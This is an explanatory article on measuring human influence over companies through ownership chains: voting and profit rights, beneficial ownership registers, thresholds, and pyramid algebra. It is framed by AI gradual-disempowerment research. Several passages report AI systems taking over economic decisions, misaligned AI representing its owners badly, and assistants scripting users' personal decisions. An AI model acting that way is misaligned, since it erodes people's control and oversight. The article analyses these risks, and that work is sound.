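# Tracing Human Influence Through Chains of Ownership

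## Why influence has to be traced through owners

An ownership chain is a sequence of owners, each holding a stake in the next, that runs from a person at the top to an operating company (a business that makes or sells something) at the bottom. Someone whose workplace pension invests in shares may be at the top of hundreds of these chains, and probably could not name most of the companies at the bottom. Working out how much say that person has over any one company is harder than looking up a shareholding, because the organizations in between make their own decisions. Economists and lawyers have worked on this problem for decades, largely to find out who runs big business groups. More recently, some artificial intelligence researchers have taken it up because they worry about whether people will keep control of an economy in which software does much of the work.

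### From a saver to a subsidiary

A teacher pays part of her salary into a pension fund, which trustees invest to pay its members when they retire. The trustees hire an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money and usually votes the shares it holds for them, and choose its index fund. An index fund buys shares in the companies on a published list, called an index, such as the S&P 500 with its roughly 500 large American firms. It puts more money into the bigger companies, so nobody at the asset manager has to judge which ones will do well.

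One company on the list is a listed parent, which means that the public can buy its shares on a stock exchange and that it controls other companies. It keeps its businesses under a holding company, which does little besides own shares. The holding company owns most of a subsidiary, a company that another company controls. The subsidiary employs the engineers, signs the contracts and runs, say, a group of data centres.

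A layer is an organization that makes decisions on behalf of those above it, and there are four layers between the teacher and the subsidiary. Tracing stops with the teacher because nobody owns her, which makes her an ultimate owner. A state can also be an ultimate owner. The links in her chain also differ in kind. The parent owns its shares in the holding company outright and can replace the directors. The teacher has a claim on the pension fund but owns no shares. She cannot sell this claim, and whether she helps choose a trustee depends on the scheme.

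### Money, votes and control

An owner can hold cash-flow rights, voting rights and control through a chain of ownership, and the proportions of each can differ. Cash-flow rights are the share of a company's profits the owner is entitled to. Voting rights are the share of votes the owner may cast at shareholder meetings, where shareholders elect directors and approve large transactions. Control is the ability to decide what the company does, and it can be far greater or far less than the owner's share of votes.

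A shareholder's control over a company can differ from their share of its profits. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns ten, with ten votes each, and outside investors own the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has a right to 10 per cent of the profits but casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 per cent. The founder can therefore decide any question that requires a simple majority, even though the outside investors receive 90 per cent of the profits.

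The teacher's case is the opposite. Most of the money reaches her, minus each intermediary's fees, but the asset manager usually holds the votes, and possibly neither of them controls the company. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues that the people who run a company generally have an advantage over its owners. Managers know how the company works and give it their full attention, whereas an investor who holds an entire index has little reason to study any single firm. In practice, the paper argues, ownership mostly protects against the worst abuses by managers. This argument concerns ordinary companies with human managers, before any automation.

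### Why AI researchers want a number

The demand for a measure of human influence comes mainly from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small and locally sensible steps, without any AI system seizing power. People influence the economy partly through deliberate acts such as strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy. Less visibly, they also influence it because firms need them as workers and customers. Wages have stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. If AI takes over the work, wages will disappear, and so will much of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, since a company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more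 expensive than a rival that does not.

The milder outcome they describe, "relative disempowerment", matters most for owners. People go on drawing income from capital or the state, and may be richer than ever, while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. Every share register could still be accurate, with humans at the top of every chain of ownership, so a researcher who counted only legal ownership would report that nothing had changed.

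Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence over the economy by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without human supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people. They would also record AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. They admit that measurement will be hard, partly because there is no outside reference point for how well an economy serves human wishes.

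*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* fairly points out that many proposed metrics of this type do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who have AI write all their code, for example, may just be getting more done. The post suggests backing up adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people concerned. A count of corporate decisions would have the same problem. A board that lets software draft every investment plan, but reads the drafts and rejects a third of them, would score as heavily automated even though its directors have given up little control, while a board that signs whatever it is given might record each decision as human.

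A better test is whether a human could have changed the result, and RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* comes closer to it. It recommends that governments and organizations track the human make-up of "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter, over time, because no single change in a gradual process looks catastrophic. It also suggests that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in high-stakes domains such as the military and critical infrastructure. The idea also applies to shareholder meetings, where any group of holders with most of the votes is decisive. But the largest holders are often funds and other companies, so to say how human such a coalition is, one has to trace each member's owners, and then the owners of those owners.

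Researchers have made more progress in measuring disempowerment in individual people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. It also found that the potential for disempowerment rose over time in user feedback data, for reasons that remain uncertain. These results concern a person's own beliefs and choices, but a shareholder can be well informed and clear about what she wants and still have no effect on the company at the end of her chain of ownership.

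### Would owning index funds protect people?

One response is that people have nothing to fear from AI as long as they own the companies. AI may do the work, but the profits go to shareholders, and if everyone owns index funds, everyone is a shareholder.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the argument more carefully. Humans own the capital now and will keep it by default, and capable AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. If they do earn wages, these may fall to the bare cost of running the systems, since more computers can be built quickly. If wages stay high, governments can tax them at over 50 per cent and distribute the proceeds. Competition does not force anyone to let AI own property, because an owner can compete just as hard by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and leaving it alone. The post says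 that a small fraction of humans will hold the capital and expects economic power to be strongly concentrated among them, but it distinguishes this from the disempowerment of humanity as a whole.

The first reply is that an index may not keep up with growth. Beren compares shareholders to the landed aristocracy just before the Industrial Revolution, who held most of the capital and ran the political system but lost their dominance within a century or two. Growth came from canals, railways and factories, much of it in new firms that began with a small loan and reinvested their profits. An investor indexed to the existing companies would have missed most of it. Today a pension fund might reach some of the new firms, but Beren describes that route as long and convoluted, with many middlemen who each take a cut and no control for the saver.

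Beren adds that if existing owners lose even 1 per cent of value to newcomers in each round of growth, they hold 0.99ⁿ of the total after *n* rounds, which falls to half after 69 rounds. Beren thinks existing owners capture less than half of new value in practice. Even if they captured exactly half, they would hold only about 3 per cent after five rounds. These figures apply only if each round replaces the entire stock of capital. If a round merely doubles the stock, losing 1 per cent of the new part reduces existing owners' share by half a per cent, so the decline takes twice as long.

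How much that matters for *human* influence depends on who the newcomers are. Wealth that passed from dukes to mill owners stayed in human hands. The human total falls only if AI systems come to hold capital for themselves, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to expect that. Beren expects independent AI agents, if they exist, to build up their own capital, but sees little direct economic incentive to create them, so the two sides are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest.

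Not everyone owns index funds. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that 42 per cent of Americans held no stock in 2022. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal holdings and 1 means that one person has everything, ownership of public stock scores well above 0.9. Even if everyone owned index funds, ownership would still be unequal, because people would hold very different amounts of them. If all American wealth were in one fund that owned all capital, and all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 today to about 0.75.

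Trammell also notes that much AI wealth has built up in private companies, which a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, cannot buy directly. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. This objection has since become somewhat weaker for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reported on 19 November that the company had begun trading on the Nasdaq and that exposure through index funds and 401(k) plans was expected to follow.

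The amounts are small, however. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), published shortly before the listing, expected only 5 to 7 per cent of the company's shares to be available to the public at first. Index providers weight a company by its tradable shares, so Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would make up between 0.05 and 0.15 per cent of its fund for the whole American market. A saver with $10,000 in that fund would own $5 to $15 worth. A saver in an S&P 500 fund would own none for at least a year, since that index requires twelve months of trading and a record of profits. The weights can grow as founders, staff and early investors sell. Until they do, index funds together could not hold even a tenth of the shares. The gains from the company's growth to a reported valuation of $1 trillion or more went to those who held shares while it was private.

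Some of those early holders may themselves be listed companies. Trammell gives the example of Microsoft, which holds a stake in OpenAI. An ordinary index fund investor has therefore owned a small part of OpenAI through Microsoft, without ever being able to buy OpenAI's shares. A list of the fund's direct holdings would not show this stake.

Nearly all of this concerns income. Even if the optimists are completely right about income, it would still be unclear whether owners can get companies to do what they want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people with wealth and truthful AI advisers could look after their interests, and that the worrying scenarios mostly need misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its users want. It acknowledges that such systems might make more and more decisions in their owners' name while representing them badly. A researcher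 would have to check layer by layer whether that is happening.

### Two errors and one question

Two errors can make an estimate of human influence too high. One is double counting, which means crediting the same influence more than once, to two holders or along two routes. Suppose the teacher's pension fund has an interest in 2 per cent of a company through an index fund. The company's register lists those shares under the asset manager, the pension fund's accounts include them, and the members' claims add up to the same 2 per cent. Adding all three gives 6 per cent. Companies that own shares in each other make the problem worse, because following the ownership in a circle can lead to counting the same stake again.

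The other error is to ignore how intentions get lost between layers. The teacher may want her savings kept out of weapons. Her trustees turn that wish, and several thousand others, into a policy of a few pages. The asset manager has many clients with different policies but only one set of votes to cast. The parent's managers then treat the outcome as one consideration among dozens. The share of the intentions coming from above that a layer carries out is called its retention. Retention may be especially low, or just especially hard to observe, in an automated layer, where software makes the decisions with little or no human review.

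Before making either correction, we have to choose how to combine stakes along a chain of ownership. This choice arises even with two companies and no software. Suppose a person holds 60 per cent of firm A, and firm A holds 55 per cent of firm B. The person's influence over firm B is 33 per cent if we multiply the two stakes, 55 per cent if we take the smaller one, and 100 per cent if we treat any stake above half as full control.

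## Drawing the map of owners

Both stakes are given in that example. For a real company, someone first has to find every owner's stake, and none of the three rules can correct for a shareholder missing from the map.

In *Global ownership and corporate control networks*, Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli (2017) treat ownership as a network. Every company, person and public body is a node, with the ultimate owners at the top, and a link labelled with a percentage runs from each shareholder to each company whose shares it holds. One percentage per link is enough to trace cash flows, but tracing influence requires two, one for cash-flow rights and one for voting rights. The two are usually equal. In *Control rights, pyramids, and the measurement of ownership concentration*, Edwards and Weichenrieder (2009) recorded the owners of 207 listed German firms in each of three years, and the largest direct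 shareholder's share of the votes differed from its share of the dividends in only 75 of the 621 records. Those 75 can be identified only if both percentages are recorded.

Tracing a company's owners starts with listing its shareholders, then the shareholders of each one that is itself a company, and continues until there are no more links to follow. Stopping after one step is often a mistake. Rungi and colleagues found that parents control 54 per cent of foreign subsidiaries through at least one other subsidiary, and that about a quarter of foreign-controlled companies look domestic to anyone who checks only the immediate shareholders. The lists can also get long, as in their data Microsoft alone had 389 subsidiaries in 79 countries.

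### Filings and databases

A listed American company attaches a list of its subsidiaries to its annual report, though it may leave out minor ones. Before its annual meeting, it also tells shareholders who holds more than 5 per cent of its voting shares and how much its directors own. Investors in the United States must also file their own reports once they hold more than 5 per cent of a class of a company's voting shares. EU law sets its lowest reporting threshold at 5 per cent of the votes, and member states can set a lower one.

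These disclosures identify whoever has power over the shares. American securities rules define a "beneficial owner" as anyone who can vote a share or decide to sell it. For an index fund, that is usually the asset manager, so the filings don't name the people whose savings are in the fund. The filings also help little once a chain reaches an unlisted shareholder, which usually has no duty to file such disclosures.

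Commercial databases, such as Moody's Orbis, combine filings and company registers from many countries. Nobody could read enough filings to cover the 53.5 million companies that Rungi and colleagues studied, or the 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020). But a database has the same gaps as the records its publisher collected, and sources that cover more companies tend to give less detail about each. Edwards and Weichenrieder, for example, had two German handbooks. One covered many more firms, but they relied mainly on the other because it had the details they needed on share classes and ownership. It ceased publication in 1994, so their data end in 1993.

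### Beneficial ownership registers

In anti-money-laundering law, a beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. A register of beneficial owners sometimes saves a researcher much of the tracing. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) reports that in 2018 campaigners used Slovakia's public register to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a major agriculture company.

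EU countries had to set up registers under a 2015 directive, and a 2018 amendment opened them to the general public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access as too great an intrusion on privacy. At least eight countries suspended access straight after the ruling, according to Transparency International EU. Fourteen formally kept their registers public, but users often had to identify themselves, pay a fee or download records one at a time.

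The EU has since rebuilt access around "legitimate interest", which applicants must show. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, describes slow progress. Member states had to put the detailed rules into national law by 10 July 2026, and on 25 September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 that had not reported doing so in full. Two months later, Austria had new rules in force, and Greece had passed a law but not yet started its access route. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had closed a consultation, and Estonia had announced a change of plan. Abbott Pugh found no new step in the other eleven. Some of the 18, including France and Luxembourg, already run some form of access.

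Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that the directive presumes a legitimate interest for journalists, civil society and academics whose work is connected to money laundering or the crimes behind it. Someone who wants to know how much say people have over an AI company would probably have to show that they have a legitimate interest.

The United States has moved further away from disclosure. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to give law enforcement a database of company owners. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury permanently exempted American companies and people from reporting and announced that it would delete what Americans had already filed, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the country still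 have to report their foreign owners. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) puts the exempt share at 99.9 per cent of businesses.

Oregon is leading a lawsuit by 20 states and the District of Columbia to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. The lawsuit has changed nothing so far, and the law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the Treasury may or may not have begun deleting. A researcher studying an unlisted American company may therefore have to rely on what the company and its investors choose to disclose.

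### How small a holder to record

Even a fully open register would leave people out, because it names only those who pass a test. The usual EU test is 25 per cent of the shares or votes. A new regulation, which applies from July 2027, keeps that figure and has a separate test for people who have control by other means. Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) adds that the threshold can fall to 15 per cent in high-risk sectors, and that a stake of exactly 25 per cent counts. This means that a company with four equal owners has all four to report, whereas a test of "more than 25 per cent" would cover none of them.

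Researchers also choose thresholds, and Mizuno and colleagues list studies that use 5, 10, 20, 25 or 50 per cent. Linotype-Hell, one of the German firms in Edwards and Weichenrieder's sample, shows the effect of this choice. In the early 1990s, Siemens held 33.33 per cent of its votes and a firm called Frega held 16.67 per cent, with the rest spread among small holders. The Siemens family had 10 per cent of Siemens. Commerzbank had 40 per cent of Frega, and three other owners had 20 per cent each.

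If we record every stake of 10 per cent or more, all seven of these holders appear. If we raise the threshold to 20 per cent, the family and Frega's stake disappear. Losing Frega's stake also removes Commerzbank and the three others, even though their stakes in Frega meet the threshold. Only Siemens is left, with no visible owner. At 50 per cent, no owners of Linotype-Hell appear.

Countries have different disclosure rules, so a threshold well above the levels they set lets a researcher compare companies across borders consistently. But Edwards and Weichenrieder find the results hard to accept in some cases, because at 20 per cent a company with one 19 per cent holder and thousands of tiny ones counts as having no large owner. For a study of one company, there is no reason to set the threshold above the lowest level its sources allow.

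Whatever the threshold, the missing votes need their own line. Half the votes in Linotype-Hell belonged to holders too small to name. If a researcher drops them and rescales the rest to 100 per cent, Siemens goes from a third of the votes to two thirds, and the map wrongly shows it as the majority owner. Savers such as the teacher fall below any threshold, so it makes sense to enter all the members of her pension fund as one group.

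A complete list of shareholders is unlikely to become widely available in Europe. Latvia required public companies to disclose every shareholder, with the number of shares and votes, in a form anyone could download in bulk, and seventeen minority shareholders objected. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) held in September that EU law does not require such disclosure and bars putting shareholders' personal data online without conditions on access.

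### When an owner's own owners are unknown

Many chains end at an unlisted firm with no ownership data, and researchers disagree about what to do next. In a 2002 study, Mara Faccio and Larry Lang classed such firms as families. They gave some justification for this in Germany, where many unlisted firms do belong to families. But the assumption covers 265 of the 704 listed German firms in their sample. If it were wrong every time, they would have overstated the share of these firms under family control by 38 percentage points.

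Edwards and Weichenrieder dropped these cases instead, because they wanted accurate data more than a representative sample. Their 207 firms came from a population of 510, and the firms they left out were much smaller on average. They acknowledge that the sample underrepresents pyramids, in which an owner controls a firm through other firms. Some pyramids remained, and tracing ownership upward changed the result in 251 of the 621 records.

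The two teams' figures agree fairly well for the 163 firms that appear in both samples. The largest owner's control averaged 49 per cent in one data set and 50 per cent in the other, although cash-flow rights averaged 40 and 44 per cent. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison covers firms whose owners Edwards and Weichenrieder could trace and doesn't show who owned the ones they dropped.

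Dropping firms is riskier than it would be if the gaps were random, because owners have some choice over where a chain becomes untraceable. Rungi and colleagues found that companies prefer offshore financial centres for the subsidiaries in the middle of a chain, probably because of low taxes and weak disclosure. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026) describes how secrecy in places like the Crown Dependencies (Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man) has helped hide people moving illicit wealth.

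Both treatments cause problems for a measure of human influence. Calling every unknown owner a family assumes that a person is at the top of the chain, which is what the study is meant to test. Leaving out companies with unknown owners hides how much is unknown. It is better to keep them, mark the owner as unknown and do the calculation twice, once as if people were behind every unknown owner and once as if none were. If the two answers are far apart, the data cannot support a single figure.

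### End points that are not people

Tracing has to stop at states because they have no owners. Dividing a state's shares among its citizens gives odd results. Mizuno and colleagues mention that the State Grid Corporation of China, which the Chinese government ultimately owns, holds 40 per cent of the National Grid Corporation of the Philippines. Philippine senators feared that the Chinese government could shut off the power in a conflict. Dividing the stake among more than a billion Chinese citizens would hide the government's ownership, which was what worried the senators.

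A state's stakes belong on a separate line from those of private individuals. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence over states as well as over companies, and a combined total would hide the loss of influence over states. The state's share may be large, since Mizuno and colleagues found that governments hold more corporate control than earlier methods had suggested.

Nobody owns a foundation either. Edwards and Weichenrieder grouped families with the foundations they had set up. That is reasonable if relatives still choose the board, but less so if the founder died long ago and the board appoints its own successors. It is therefore useful to record who appoints the board. If a family does, tracing can continue through that link, which carries control but no cash-flow rights.

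Edwards and Weichenrieder also stopped at cooperatives, foreign parents and companies with no large shareholder. These all have owners, and stopping there is a choice about how much work to do, so the map should mark them differently from a state. The insurer Allianz held the largest stake in its own largest shareholder and so appeared to control itself. They made a special decision to class it as a company with no large owner.

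### A record for one link

Suppose an unlisted data-centre company has 800 voting shares and 200 non-voting shares, all with the same dividend. Its parent holds 480 of the voting shares, a partner firm holds the other 320, and outside investors hold the non-voting ones. The record for the parent's link might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder and company | Parent, data-centre company |
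| Period | From 1 March 2024; last check 1 December 2026 |
| Source and threshold | Company's own share register; no threshold |
| Cash-flow rights | 48% (480 of 1,000 shares) |
| Voting rights | 60% (480 of 800 votes) |
| Share classes and limits | 200 non-voting shares; no multiple votes; no voting cap |
| Majority needed | Over 50% for most matters; 75% for a merger |
| Board appointment rights | Parent names three of five directors, partner names two |
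| Shareholder agreements | Partner must consent to the sale of any site |
| Who casts the votes | Parent's board |
| Status of holder | Listed company; owners known down to 5% |

The parent can win any ordinary vote, and it names most of the board, but it needs the partner's agreement to approve a merger or sell a site. Recording only "60 per cent" would not show this. A voting cap, which limits how many votes one holder may cast, can also leave a large shareholder with less power than its stake suggests.

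Board seats need their own entry because shareholders do not always fill all of them. In German companies with 2,000 or more employees, the staff generally elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. But the shareholders' side can choose the chairman alone, and the chairman has a second vote to break ties. In smaller listed companies, the staff usually elect a third of the board.

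Shareholder agreements are the hardest entry to fill in because they are private contracts that the parties often have no duty to publish. When a search turns up no agreement, "none found" is more accurate than "none", since an unpublished one may exist.

The dates matter because the links in a chain usually come from different documents. A map that joins a 2023 filing to a 2026 register may describe a group that never existed in that form. Banks have a similar problem with their customers, and on 2 December 2026 the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority published guidelines on monitoring business relationships over time. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) shows how to record a change of parent in BODS, an open data format for beneficial ownership. A researcher can do the same in a spreadsheet by giving the old link an end date and adding a row for the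 new one, which keeps the earlier map.

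## Multiply, take the weakest link, or look for a majority

After finishing the map, a researcher can return to choosing among the three rules for combining stakes. The first case is the chain in which a person holds 60 per cent of firm A, which holds 55 per cent of firm B. For now, we assume that every share has one vote and the same dividend.

If a person owns 60 per cent of firm A and firm A owns 55 per cent of firm B, the three rules give different results. The multiplication rule multiplies all the stakes in the chain, which gives 33 per cent (0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33). The weakest-link rule takes the smallest stake, which is 55 per cent. The majority rule replaces every stake above 50 per cent with 100 per cent and every other stake with zero, then multiplies, which gives 100 per cent. If firm A sells shares and its stake in firm B falls to 49 per cent, multiplication gives 29.4 per cent,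 the weakest link is 49 per cent, and the majority rule gives zero.

Some of this disagreement goes away once we ask about money and votes separately, because for money only multiplication works.

### Why profits multiply

Suppose firm B pays out its entire profit of $100. Firm A receives $55, and firm B's other shareholders receive $45. If firm A pays out its $55, the person gets 60 per cent, or $33, and firm A's other shareholders get $22. The $33, $22 and $45 add up to $100, so every dollar has one recipient. The weakest-link rule would credit the person with $55, including $22 that belongs to other people, and the majority rule would credit the person with the whole $100.

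The result holds even if firm A keeps the $55 instead of paying a dividend, because its shares should then be worth more and the person owns 60 per cent of them. The 33 per cent is the person's share of firm B's profits before subtracting taxes, fees and payments to firm A's lenders, who get paid before shareholders.

When shares carry different rights, multiplying the dividend percentages gives an owner's share of the profits. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) describes the holdings of Sweden's Wallenberg family around 1990. Family trusts had 40 per cent of the votes but only about 20 per cent of the equity in the holding company Investor. Investor had about 95 per cent of the votes but less than 7 per cent of the equity in the appliance maker Electrolux. Multiplying the equity stakes gives the trusts less than 1.4 per cent of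 Electrolux's profits, whereas multiplying the votes would wrongly give 38 per cent.

### The algebra of a pyramid

A pyramid can produce the same kind of gap with ordinary shares. Bebchuk and colleagues consider a row of *n* companies. The owner holds a fraction s₁ of company 1, company 1 holds s₂ of company 2, and so on down to company *n*, which has all the real assets. If every stake is above half, the owner chooses the board of company 1, that board casts the majority of votes at company 2, and control passes all the way down. The owner's share of the profits, which they call α, is the product of the stakes:

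α = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

When every stake in a chain of n companies is the same size, s, α = sⁿ. The lowest stake that can give control is roughly half, which makes α about 0.5ⁿ. With three companies, the owner receives about 12.5 per cent of the profits. A long enough chain can make α as small as the owner likes without any loss of formal control.

Bebchuk and colleagues set the minimum at exactly half. The majority rule requires at least one share more than half at each level. An owner with 51 per cent at every level of a seven-company chain gets 0.9 per cent of the bottom company's profits. If that company is worth $1 billion, and the others have no debts and own nothing else, the owner's stake is worth about $9 million. Outside shareholders at the seven levels own the rest but cannot outvote the owner at any level.

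A thin stake also changes what the owner wants the company to do. Suppose a controller has to choose between two projects, and the less valuable one comes with a larger private benefit, such as a contract for a business the controller owns separately. The controller keeps all of the private benefit but only a fraction α of everything else, so a project with total value *V* and private benefit *b* is worth α(*V* − *b*) + *b* to the controller. Comparing the two projects shows that the controller prefers the worse one whenever

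value lost < ((1 − α) / α) × private benefit gained

If the extra private benefit is 3 per cent of the worse project's value, a controller with half the profits will give up a better project only when it is less than 3 per cent more valuable. The limit rises to 27 per cent for a controller with a tenth of the profits, and it is 21 per cent for the owner of the three-company pyramid. Financial economists want both numbers because the owner's 12.5 per cent share of the profits is little help in identifying who runs the company, but it helps a lot in estimating how much that person's control may cost everyone else.

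Real pyramids often separate control from profits less than the algebra allows. In the late 1990s, the Godrej family in India held 67 per cent of Godrej Soaps through a private company, and Godrej Soaps held 65 per cent of an agricultural business. The family therefore controlled the agricultural business and had a claim to about 44 per cent of its profits (67 per cent of 65 per cent). Almeida and Wolfenzon (2004), in *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups*, argue that such cases are common and that the usual explanation of pyramids, that families use them to separate control from profits, cannot account for them. A family with only that aim could issue non-voting shares instead of adding a company.

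In one theory, families build pyramids to get at cash. If a family owns half of a firm with $100 million in retained profits, it can take out only $50 million as a dividend to set up a new business itself. If the firm sets up the new business instead, the family can direct the full $100 million, but it must share the new business's profits with the firm's other shareholders. The theory predicts more pyramids where the law protects small investors badly. It also implies that a researcher cannot infer the gap between control and profits from the number of layers, since two links of 90 per cent still leave the family at the top with 81 per cent of the profits.

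### Votes and the weakest link

Suppose a person owns 60 per cent of firm A, which owns 55 per cent of firm B. Multiplying the stakes gives the person's share of firm B's profits, 33 per cent, but it doesn't measure their control over firm B's votes. Firm A casts its 55 per cent as a single block, and the person chooses the board that decides how to vote. Firm A's other shareholders own 40 per cent of it, but their stake doesn't make the block any smaller. Economists who study control have therefore mostly used a different rule.

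They usually trace it to La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, which appeared in a journal the following year. The study covered the 20 largest listed firms in each of 27 mostly rich economies, along with some smaller firms. It counted a firm as having an ultimate owner if a chain of stakes connected the two and every stake carried more than 20 per cent of the votes. If an individual has 27 per cent of one listed company and that company has 43 per cent of another, the individual controls both. If the stakes are 19 and 23 per cent, the second company is controlled by the first, which has no controlling owner.

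La Porta and colleagues chose a 20 per cent threshold because they thought it was usually enough for effective control, and they noted that most of the ultimate owners they found also took part in management. When they lowered the threshold to 10 per cent, the share of large firms with no controlling owner fell from 36 to 24 per cent.

The 1998 draft gives an owner the votes cast by the last company in the chain, provided that the owner controls every company above it. Oddly, it does not take the smallest stake in the chain. The Li Ka-shing family of Hong Kong had 35 per cent of Cheung Kong, which had 43.9 per cent of Hutchison Whampoa. By that wording, the family controls 43.9 per cent of the votes in Hutchison. The weakest link is 35 per cent, the product is 15 per cent, and under the majority rule the family controls none of the votes.

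*Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2002) measures control by the smallest stake in the chain. In its example, a family owns 11 per cent of firm A, which owns 21 per cent of firm B. The family controls 11 per cent of firm B, "the weakest link in the chain of control rights", and is entitled to about 2 per cent of its profits. The rule spread with the large data sets built around it. *Who controls East Asian corporations* (Claessens, Djankov and Lang, 1999) traced the owners of 2,980 firms in nine economies and found that more than half had a single controlling shareholder. *The ultimate ownership of Western European corporations* (Faccio and Lang) covered 5,232 firms in 13 countries and classed 44 per cent as family-controlled.

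The rule was practical because, as Edwards and Weichenrieder note, it is easy to apply with the high thresholds that make companies in different countries comparable. A minimum is above 20 per cent exactly when every link is above 20 per cent, so the search along a chain can stop at the first link of 20 per cent or less. Multiplying the links gives no such shortcut. Two links of 30 per cent make 9 per cent, and finding every product above 5 per cent would mean following far more stakes.

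Problems arose when researchers used the result as a quantity. La Porta and colleagues' rule sorted firms into those with an owner and those without. They chose not to measure the concentration of ownership, because a proper measure would need a theory of how large shareholders deal with one another, which they did not have. When a regression uses "11 per cent control" as a variable, it is hard to say what the figure refers to, because the family doesn't have 11 per cent of the votes in firm B whether or not it controls firm A. If it controls firm A, it can direct all 21 per cent of the votes that firm A casts in firm B. If it doesn't, it may be unable to direct any.

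All these rules can do badly, as the Canadian company Barrick Gold shows. Peter Munk, its founder, chairman and chief executive, had 79.7 per cent of the votes but only 7.3 per cent of the capital in Horsham, a listed holding company that owned 16.3 per cent of Barrick. This gave him about 1.2 per cent of Barrick's profits. Multiplying the votes gave 13 per cent, the weakest link was 16.3 per cent, and the majority rule gave zero. La Porta and colleagues had to class Barrick as having no controlling owner at the 20 per cent threshold, although they wrote that Munk "evidently" controlled it. Part of his power came from the jobs he held, which none of the rules count.

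### Chains that should not score the same

Edwards and Weichenrieder object that the weakest-link rule has no theory behind it, and they illustrate the problem with two pairs of chains, all of which the rule scores at 25 per cent. The first pair compares an owner with 26 per cent of a company that holds 25 per cent of another to an owner whose chain has links of 90 and 25 per cent. The second compares a single direct stake of 25 per cent to four successive links of 25 per cent.

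| Chain | Multiplication | Weakest link | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26%, then 25% | 6.5% | 25% | 0 |
| 90%, then 25% | 22.5% | 25% | 0 |
| 25% directly | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 25% four times in a row | 0.4% | 25% | 0 |

An owner with 90 per cent of the intermediate company is certain to win any ordinary vote there, while an owner with 26 per cent can lose. An owner at the top of four links may have to win votes at four separate meetings, and could lose any of them. Neither the weakest-link rule nor the majority rule captures these differences, since every chain contains a link of 25 per cent.

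Multiplication puts each pair in the right order, but its numbers are doubtful. The owner with 90 per cent of the intermediate company can direct all 25 per cent of the votes that company holds in the one below, so 22.5 per cent is too low. For the long chain, 0.4 per cent could be far too low. If the other three quarters of each company belonged to thousands of small shareholders who rarely vote, a holder with 25 per cent would win most shareholder votes, and control could pass down all four links with little loss. But if somebody else held 51 per cent of even one of the companies, the owner's influence through the chain would probably be close to nothing. Voting power indices take account of who holds the rest of the shares, which none of the three rules does.

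The majority rule at least has a clear meaning, which is control that other shareholders cannot vote away. Bebchuk and colleagues deliberately restricted their analysis to this kind of control. They acknowledged that a minority shareholder often controls a company whose other shares are widely spread, but a takeover bidder can end that control. The rule's drawback is that a tiny difference in votes around 50 per cent determines whether a shareholder counts as having control. The rule also fails when a decision needs a larger majority. In Germany, for example, a merger usually needs 75 per cent of the votes at the shareholders' meeting.

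### A test on share prices

Edwards and Weichenrieder also tested the weakest-link rule against data. Theory suggests that a company's shares should be worth more when its largest owner is entitled to more of the profits, because that owner loses more from bad decisions. More control without a larger share of the profits could raise or lower the shares' value, since the owner can use it to monitor the managers or to take private benefits. Edwards and Weichenrieder looked for these effects in their sample of German firms, using the ratio of each firm's market value (what investors pay for its equity) to its book value (the equity's value in the accounts).

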